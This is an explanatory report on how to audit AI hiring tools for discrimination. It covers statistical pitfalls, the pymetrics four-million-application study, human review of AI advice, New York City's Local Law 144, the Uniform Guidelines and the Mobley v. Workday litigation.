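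### Many subgroups

Two sexes, two races and two disability statuses make eight subgroups. If the tool treats everyone alike, an auditor who compares seven of them with the eighth at the usual 5% significance threshold has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁷). This figure is approximate because it assumes the tests are independent, but they share a comparison group.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rarer but real discrimination harder to detect. In the example with 40 applicants, the gap would be significant in a single test if the tool advanced 8 or fewer. With seven tests and the correction, the tool would have to advance 5 or fewer, a ratio of about 0.31.

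Having many small subgroups can also distort the impact ratio, which divides each subgroup's rate by the highest rate. One of them will probably have a high rate by luck, and that lowers the ratios of all the others.

**Example – a fair tool that looks unfair**

A tool gives every applicant the same 30% chance, whatever their subgroup. Eight subgroups of 40 people apply.

By chance alone, the highest rate will typically be around 40% and the lowest around 20%, so the auditor reports an impact ratio of about 0.5.

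Chance does not explain the résumé-matching results. About five of the 108 tests across the four subgroup comparisons would be significant by chance, but all 27 tests comparing white men with Black men favored white men.

### Borrowing from other groups

An auditor can get a steadier estimate for a small subgroup by combining its own figures with those of larger groups. Statisticians call this partial pooling. One version is

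pooled estimate = *w* × (subgroup's own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (additive prediction),

*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the subgroup's own estimate and τ is how far subgroups usually stray from the additive prediction. A small, noisy subgroup gets a low *w* and moves most of the way towards the prediction.

Suppose the effects of race and gender together predict a ratio of 0.90 for the 40 Black women, whose own ratio is 0.75. If we assume τ is 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, *w* is about 0.27 and the pooled ratio is 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold. If we assume τ is 0.5 instead, *w* is about 0.81 and the pooled ratio falls below the threshold, to 0.78.

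An employer with eight subgroups has little data for estimating τ, and a template audit cannot supply its value. Setting τ to zero gives a subgroup's own figures no weight, much as the court did in *DeGraffenreid*. Pooling is still useful, but the auditor should publish the raw counts beside the pooled figure and show how the result changes with τ.

An audit can also pool results across models. Wang and colleagues treated the effect in each assistant as a draw from a distribution of possible effects, then estimated the average and spread. All 20 assistants favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, so the averages are a fair guide to the direction of the effect in the single assistant that an employer's tool runs on. The average is a poorer guide for disability, because it was a penalty but some assistants favoured disabled candidates.

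### The groups that names leave out

Names can signal sex, race and, to some extent, age, but they don't signal disability. Wilson and Caliskan cite an experiment in which ChatGPT ranked résumés with a disability-related award first in only 25% of cases, even though an award ought to help an applicant. A test that varied only names would have missed this considerable effect.

Wang and colleagues could test disability because their résumés stated it, which real applicants may prefer not to do. They also treated disability as a single category, so if a model penalized blind applicants but not deaf ones, their results would show a moderate penalty for both. The penalty also varied by occupation. In occupations with average pay and employment, it rose from about 4% where disabled workers were rarest to about 9% where they were most common.

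None of these hiring studies included non-binary applicants. Wang and colleagues' résumés listed every candidate as male or female, and the name-based studies sorted names into the same two groups. In a template audit, an auditor can start a sentence with "The non-binary person works as a", but testing a screener is harder. The auditor would have to add pronouns or membership of an organisation to the résumé, then check whether the model reacts to the applicant's gender or to the unfamiliar line.

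Audits need other signals to cover other missing groups, such as graduation years for age. In Bone and colleagues' study, the share of applicants whom nearly all of the assistants rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the subgroups.

Even when names signal race and gender as intended, an audit that compares only the named groups with each other can miss a penalty that applies equally to all of them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without one. One model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower with a name than without, whether the name suggested a man or a woman, and whether it suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant.

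## What do real applicants' outcomes show that a model audit cannot?

Records of real applicants' outcomes reflect the whole hiring process, whereas a model audit measures only the model's output. Auditors put different names on the same résumé and keep everything else constant, but real applicants differ in more than their names. The employer also decides what the job requires and how many people to interview, other filters remove applicants before or after the model scores them, and a recruiter may overrule the result.

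### Who applies, and for what

An employer's impact ratio depends on its applicants as well as its tool. The ratio can change if the employer makes a special effort to recruit a disadvantaged group, or if discrimination discourages that group from applying (Raghavan and Kim, 2024, *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*).

**Example – a recruitment drive**

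If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 100 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

The next year, the employer advertises through a network for women returning to work. The same men and women apply, along with 50 new women who have less recent experience. The tool advances 10 of the new women. It now advances 50 of 150 women, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

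More women reach the interview than before, but the employer is now below the four-fifths threshold. The model hasn't changed, so an audit of it would give the same result in both years.

Job requirements have a similar effect. If fewer women than men hold a licence that the job requires, filtering for it lowers the women's ratio before any model processes a résumé.

### The same model with two cut-offs

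A stricter cut-off can lower the impact ratio even though the model's preference stays the same, as in the earlier table of pass rates. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, one group's average is lower by *d* standard deviations, and the cut-off lies *c* standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, then

impact ratio = Φ(−*c* − *d*) / Φ(−*c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The bottom of the fraction is the higher-scoring group's pass rate, and the top is the other group's.

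**Example – a clerk and a graduate trainee**

An employer uses one model for two jobs, and in both the groups' average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations. For the clerk's job, the cut-off is the higher-scoring group's average (*c* = 0), so half of that group passes, compared with 42.1% of the other group. The impact ratio is 0.421 / 0.5 ≈ 0.84.

For the graduate traineeship, only 5% of the higher-scoring group passes, so *c* = 1.645 and 3.25% of the other group passes. The ratio is 0.0325 / 0.05 ≈ 0.65.

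The model meets the four-fifths rule in one job but not in the other, although the difference in scores between the groups is the same in both. With this difference, the ratio of the groups' pass rates drops below 0.8 once fewer than about 36% of the higher-scoring group pass.

Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate the ratio between two groups' pass rates for many combinations of score gap and pass rate. When the groups' average scores differ by more than half a standard deviation, a tool typically fails the four-fifths rule unless about 90% or more of the higher-scoring group pass.

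The number of applicants can therefore change the ratio too. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022. An employer that still holds the same number of interviews has to cut its pass rate to about a third of what it was. If the higher-scoring group's pass rate falls from 45% to 15%, the ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.72, even if the gap between the groups' scores stays at 0.2 standard deviations.

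These are all expected values, and the result for a single pool of applicants can differ from them considerably. Sackett and colleagues describe an employer that selects 30 people from 300, of whom 60 belong to a minority. If the minority's average score is 0.2 standard deviations lower, the expected ratio is about 0.7, but nearly half of such pools would have a ratio of 0.8 or more.

### Four million applications

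*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a hiring tool's real recommendations. It uses data from the tool's vendor, pymetrics, on about 4.2 million applications that about 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers, for 1,746 positions, between December 2018 and December 2022.

The tool scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. It was not a language model and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The tool labelled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those who scored lower "do not recommend".

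The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, refers to "AI hiring algorithms", which a reader could take to mean language models, though the article itself explains the pymetrics games. The study's figures are good evidence about two problems that any vendor's tool could have, whatever kind of model it uses: averages that hide disparities, and many employers relying on one vendor. They are not evidence about how often a language model discriminates.

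### Pooling positions

Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was about 0.90 of the rate for white applicants (0.525 / 0.583), which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately, as the federal guidelines on selection procedures had specified. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

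| Group | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, it would have recommended about 41,000 more of their applications. The percentages in the last column are shares of applications. Stanford HAI's summary gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but the share who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.

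The average across jobs can hide a disparity when the tool favours a group in some jobs and disfavours it in others, and even when the tool disfavours the group in every job.

**Example – one vendor, two jobs**

A vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job. Most of the Black applicants apply for the warehouse job, where the tool is lenient with everyone.

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Black rate / white rate |
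|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 540 of 900 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.02 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, but the vendor can truthfully report that it advances Black applicants slightly more often overall.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also produce a racial disparity that exists in neither job. For example, a tool might advance 80% of warehouse applicants and 30% of finance applicants, regardless of race. If 90% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants applied to the warehouse, and the rest applied to finance, the tool would advance 75% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants overall.

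Pooling positions hid nearly all the disparities even when Bommasani and colleagues grouped similar jobs by broad occupation. The ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

Both the pooled and the separate figures depend on applicants who stated their race, and about 60% did not. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact, partly because positions with too few answers dropped out of the analysis. Applicants who answered may also differ from those who didn't, which could make the ratios for individual positions too high or too low.

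About half of the Black women in the data (50.8%) applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 30.7% for all Black applicants. Part of this difference probably arises because the subgroup analysis compares each group with the most recommended of a larger number of groups, which tends to lower the ratios. Across all positions, the tool recommended Black women (53.0%) about as often as Black men (52.0%).

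A model audit could not have produced the table of positions. The applicants played mostly the same games everywhere, and the vendor says it adjusts each model to reduce bias. The positions differed in the employees whose play each classifier was trained to recognize and in the people who applied.

### One vendor, many employers

Someone who applies to several employers normally expects each to make its own decision. Applicants to pymetrics' clients could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any other application in that time. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so someone who applied to two of those employers could receive exactly the same score for both.

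Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the tool. The figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴) if the decisions had been independent and every position had turned down 41.8% of applications, the average in the data. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Only 522 people submitted exactly ten applications, so that 4% is roughly 20 people, compared with about 3,600 in the four-application group.

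Bommasani and colleagues compare this result with a correspondence study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in their own data may be a distinctive feature of relying on one vendor.

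The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which left hardly any weak candidates for all the companies to turn down. Real applicants vary, and even employers with separate tools would tend to reject the same unqualified people. The researchers acknowledge that the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were. When two employers use the same model, an applicant's identical scores are clearly due to the shared vendor, but few people in the data applied to two such employers. It is uncertain how much of the remaining overlap in rejections comes from the vendor.

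The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. So some of the vendor's other models would have recommended the people whom the tool rejected everywhere they applied, but those people would have needed to apply widely. When the researchers drew positions from those that similar applicants had applied to, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

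Employers that buy the same language-model tool could face the same problem, and Bone and colleagues' simulations suggest that even assistants from different developers reject many of the same people. The size of the effect in the pymetrics data doesn't apply to these tools, because it depends on how similar the vendor's models were and on that vendor's reuse of one set of game results.

### Does a human reviewer correct the model?

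A recommendation from pymetrics only passed an applicant on to a recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues do not know what the employers did next, but they think employers very likely rejected the people the tool did not recommend. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for anyone to read them all.

When a recruiter sees only the applicants whom the tool has advanced, the effects of the two steps multiply:

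overall ratio = tool's ratio × recruiter's ratio.

If the tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, and the recruiter then interviews half of each group, the final rates are 25% and 15%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is still 0.6, even though the recruiter treated both groups equally. To equalize the final rates, the recruiter would have to interview the remaining women at 1.67 times the men's rate. Two small disparities can also combine into a larger one. A tool with a ratio of 0.90 and a recruiter with a ratio of 0.85 both pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio of 0.77 fails it.

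A recruiter who sees every applicant along with the tool's advice has a better chance of correcting that advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct such advice. Of 575 people recruited online, 528 provided usable data. In each task, participants received a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants could complete up to four tasks, the first without AI advice and the others with simulated AI recommendations.

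Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate bias, favouring one group about three quarters of the time. This was the average level in a simulation with the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's study. When the bias was severe, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to choose three people, so they nearly always had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated probability that they chose more white candidates than others.

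| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The participants showed no significant preference without advice or with neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. They resisted severely biased advice only slightly.

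These percentages must be converted to selection rates before an impact ratio can be calculated. In a high-status job with severe bias towards white candidates, 90% of participants chose two white candidates and one other, and the rest did the reverse. White candidates therefore had a selection rate of about 95% and the others about 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias towards white candidates, the ratio was 0.71. It could not fall below 0.5 in this design, because each group always got at least one of the three places.

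In some conditions, participants followed the AI's advice even though they rated its quality as poor. They were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when it gave no advice.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow the AI against a better candidate. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without passing over a better candidate. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the results do not show whether people would notice an obviously bad recommendation. They might sometimes miss one, since participants chose the unqualified candidate without any such recommendation in 15% of the original tasks, which the researchers excluded. Most participants had little or no hiring experience.

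The researchers also tested a possible remedy. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They then chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. This is too little evidence for an employer to rely on such a test to correct its tool.

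### Recruiters who can look further

Professional recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a text-matching model recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiters could check this list, search the database themselves, or do both. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy.

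The ratio here is the share of women in the database whom the model or recruiter selected, divided by the share of men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| *Vacancies where the recruiter checked the list* | |
| The model's top picks | 0.71 |
| People the recruiter contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People the recruiter found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.85 |
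| *Vacancies where the recruiter skipped the list* | |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.81 |

The recruiters corrected part of the imbalance through their choices from the model's list, and more of it by considering people who weren't on the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from them, so they may simply have disagreed with the model's recommendations about who suited the job.

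The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 is less clear evidence that checking the list made recruiters fairer than searching alone. Recruiters chose when to check it, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

The Jobindex recruiters could replace a recommended candidate with anyone in a large database, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had four similar candidates and four minutes. Human review is therefore more likely to correct a tool if the reviewers see the people it ranked low and have time to read about them. An applicant who is told that "a human makes the final decision" does not learn whether either is true. If an employer's recruiters almost never interview someone the tool did not recommend, the tool is in practice making the rejections, and the employer could check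 this by counting those interviews.

### A disparity does not identify its cause

Outcome data show what happened to applicants, which a model audit cannot, but they don't show which part of the hiring process caused it. The pymetrics data show adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions, although the tool contains no language model. If an employer that uses a language model has the same ratios, the cause may be the model, a licence requirement, a strict cut-off, the recruiters or differences between the applicants.

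Suppose the only two influences on a group's average score are its qualifications and a penalty that the model applies to its names. Then

observed gap = gap in qualifications + penalty.

An employer's records show only the combined effect of the model's penalty and any difference in qualifications. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations between men's and women's scores could come entirely from either one. A penalty can also leave no gap at all. If the women who apply are better qualified by 0.2 standard deviations and the model deducts 0.2 for their names, men and women pass at the same rate and the impact ratio is 1. Every woman still gets a lower score than an equally qualified man, and a correspondence audit would detect that difference.

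The Jobindex ratios compare the people selected with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. Because the recruiters had many vacancies for workers such as electricians and mechanics, a model that ignored gender would still recommend more men. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing people within the same job category, and recruiters still contacted female electricians at 0.59 times the rate for male electricians. But electricians may differ greatly in training and experience, so even this figure does not separate bias from qualifications.

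Raghavan and Kim explain that a disparity in selection rates is only a first step for a court. The same is true for an auditor. Adverse impact in one position is a good reason to examine the tool used there, but the auditor still has to find out whether the language model or something else in the process caused it.

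## What do regulators and courts accept as evidence about a hiring tool?

Employment law is mostly about how employers select people, so regulators and courts want evidence about the tool or about what happened to applicants. None of the main regimes requires evidence about how a general model completes sentences.

| Regime | Object of the test | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The tool's selection or scoring rates by sex and race | An independent auditor |
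| The federal Uniform Guidelines, now on their way out | The employer's selection procedure for a particular job | The employer, who can sometimes borrow another's study |
| A disparate-impact lawsuit | The practice that excluded the applicants | The plaintiff, then the employer |
| The EU's AI Act, from December 2027 | The hiring system and its data | The company that provides the system |

### What New York City requires

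New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has assessed the tool's disparate impact within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, places the duty to comply on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on its vendor (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An audit of the language model inside the tool would not satisfy the law.

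If the tool advances or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The groups come from a federal form with seven racial or ethnic categories and two sexes, which makes 14 combinations. An employer therefore has to publish results for Black women even when the totals for women and for Black applicants show no disparity.

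If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

scoring rate = (group members who score above the median of all applicants) / (all group members).

The median is convenient, but few employers interview half of their applicants.

**Example – an audit at the median**

Suppose two groups of equal size apply. Their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other group score above the median for all applicants, so the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.85.

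The employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, which includes about 6% of the higher-scoring group and 4% of the other. The ratio of these two rates, 0.66, does not appear in the audit.

The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of people in the category and their rate, and justify the omission, as CIO Dive reported when the city published its final rule. Because the cutoff is a percentage, it doesn't track how precisely a group's rate can be measured. The auditor can omit a group of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants, although its selection rate would be accurate to within about two points, but must keep a group of 10 in a pool of 500, where one more success would raise the group's rate by ten points.

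### Whose data the auditor may use

The audit must normally use historical data, which New York City defines as data collected while an employer was using the tool to assess people. The data may come from several employers. According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), an employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or if it also gives the auditor its own data, however little it has.

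An employer could meet that second condition by adding 50 applicants to a pool of 100,000 from elsewhere, but the ratios would reveal almost nothing about those 50. Pooling can also hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. New York City's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* says the audit summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor obtained or generated the data. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines test data as data that are not historical, so matched résumés with different names would presumably qualify if the auditor ran them through the tool. Completions of "The woman works as a ..." would not help, because they contain no selection decisions or applicant scores.

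Many tools fall outside the law. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). An employer that uses a model's score as one of three equally weighted factors needs no audit, even if the score determines the outcome in most close cases.

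The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence. The required audits don't cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit" because the audits measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender.

### How New York City has enforced it

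In a December 2025 report, the State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company had posted the results.

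The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review provides no evidence about companies that published none. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use a covered tool, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it does.

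Most of the published audits met the four-fifths rule. The researchers suspected that employers were more likely to publish favourable results, because a lawyer may consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to publish evidence of discrimination. If they are right, an average of the published ratios would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why it receives so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Lawyers at DLA Piper expect stricter enforcement. That is plausible for employers that publish audits, but an employer that publishes nothing may still be fairly safe unless somebody complains and the complaint reaches DCWP.

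### When evidence from one employer counts for another

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 dealt with a version of the transfer problem long before language models. If a selection procedure had adverse impact, the employer generally had to show that it was valid, meaning that it predicted or measured performance in the job. Many employers had too few workers for a study of their own. Section 7 of the guidelines therefore let an employer borrow another employer's study, or a test publisher's, under three conditions:

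1. The study meets the guidelines' technical standards and clearly shows that the procedure is valid.
2. Job analyses show that people in the two jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours.
3. The study tests the procedure's fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant part of the borrower's labour market. An employer could use a study without this part for a while if it could not feasibly test fairness itself.

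Even then, the employer could not rely on the study if other differences were likely to affect validity or fairness significantly. Under the guidelines, employers could not substitute a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional literature or customers' testimonials for evidence. They also remained responsible for the procedure, even if someone else had supplied the study.

**Example – borrowing a study**

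Suppose a bank has shown that a résumé scorer predicts how well its accounts clerks perform, and a hospital wants to use the same scorer. The hospital may be able to rely on the bank's study if job analyses show that accounts clerks do much the same work at both places, and if the bank tested fairness for the groups the hospital recruits from.

The hospital can't use the study to justify scoring ward receptionists, whose work is different from that of accounts clerks. If the vendor has since replaced the language model in the scorer, the study describes a tool that no longer exists, and the hospital would be unwise to rely on the study even for accounts clerks.

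In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its test for new applicants with a study of experienced, mostly white workers, many of them in senior jobs. The applicants were younger, less experienced and more often nonwhite. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody had analysed what skills the different jobs required.

By these standards, a vendor that offered a base model's low stereotype score as proof that its screener was fair would not meet even the first condition. The score comes from a different procedure and doesn't measure whether anyone can do a job. The standards apply less exactly to critics who use a high score as a warning, because the guidelines governed evidence in defence of a test. It is still sensible to ask critics the guidelines' question about which differences between the two settings could change the result.

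The guidelines are losing their official force now that the EEOC has voted to rescind their selection standards. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still cite *Albemarle* as precedent, but they now have to find evidence without much help from the federal government, which has been difficult in the main lawsuit over AI screening.

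### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. Other applicants have since joined the case. They say Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this. The judge has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

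Most headlines about *Mobley v. Workday* concern rulings on whether the case may continue. Workday has asked the court several times to dismiss claims, and the court decides such a motion on the law rather than the evidence. In the motion, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

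In the latest of these rulings, on June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs sue under California's employment discrimination law because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools pick up signs of disability such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). None of this establishes whether the tools discriminate.

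The threshold was also low in May 2025, when the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the standard as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs will have to

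- show a significant disparate impact on a protected group,
- identify the specific practice or criterion responsible, and
- show that the practice caused the disparity.

Workday could then try to justify the practice. The usual justification in an age case is a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to establish than the business necessity Title VII requires.

The long runs of rejections are a good illustration of the difference. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that applicants submitted over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be

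(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a million people each sent 100 applications, nearly 400 of them would get no offers by luck alone. Many more would get none because their qualifications were weaker than average. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, which suggests that no person read the application but doesn't show why the software rejected it.

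### Which tool, and which employer?

The court has limited the collective, the group of people who join the age claim, to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and did not recommend. If an employer chose the criteria and the software only applied them, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs therefore need to know which features each employer had switched on, not just that an applicant was rejected.

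The 2025 order also accepts, for now, that the plaintiffs can prove a net disparity across many employers, even if some employers show none. This could weaken their case if Workday's net disparity turns out to be as small as that of pymetrics.

The complaint also mentions the pymetrics games, alleging that a Workday feature connects employers to pymetrics. Workday told the court that the feature only links to other companies' software. The study of pymetrics does not settle that dispute, and its figures do not describe Workday's own résumé tools.

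### Evidence the plaintiffs cannot get

Workday has tested its tools for bias and says it does so "rigorously" (Sellers, 2026, in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs in the bias case against it asked for the data from those tests, but a magistrate judge denied the request on May 29, 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

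The same judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that in July the court also found that Workday does not possess the data, which is kept in separate, password-protected customer accounts. Some of the employers had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.

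The magistrate judge did order Workday to give the plaintiffs workforce reports and federal contractor documents about itself, since it hires with the same tools. These documents may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they cover only one employer.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case against Workday as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If the judge agrees to break it up, its members would have to pursue their claims individually. Workday argues that for most members there is "no evidence" that its AI scored or screened them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave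 no opinion on causation. In 2025, the court had suggested that the parties could use graduation years in place of age when looking for people to notify.

Workday also argues that the applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. But applicants could report similar outcomes even if a feature caused a serious disparity. If it cut the chance of an interview from 6% to 4% for older applicants only, people who applied to either set of employers would still report rejection or silence more than nine times out of ten. To detect the difference, an expert would need the interview rates of younger and older applicants at both sets of employers.

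Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. By then the parties will have litigated for four years, mostly over who can sue whom and who holds the data.

The court's orders and the published accounts of the parties' filings mention no audit of a base model or any other general language model. The plaintiffs argue that the bias comes from data on employers' existing workforces. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. If the judge accepts that argument, evidence about one Workday feature may not count against another. A stereotype score for a general model would be even less directly related to the disputed features.

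### States that weigh an employer's testing

Some states treat bias testing as evidence without requiring a particular test. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. That includes the quality, scope and date of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. A recent test of the employer's own tool on its own applicants could help its defence, but a test of the base model would presumably be weaker evidence because of its scope.

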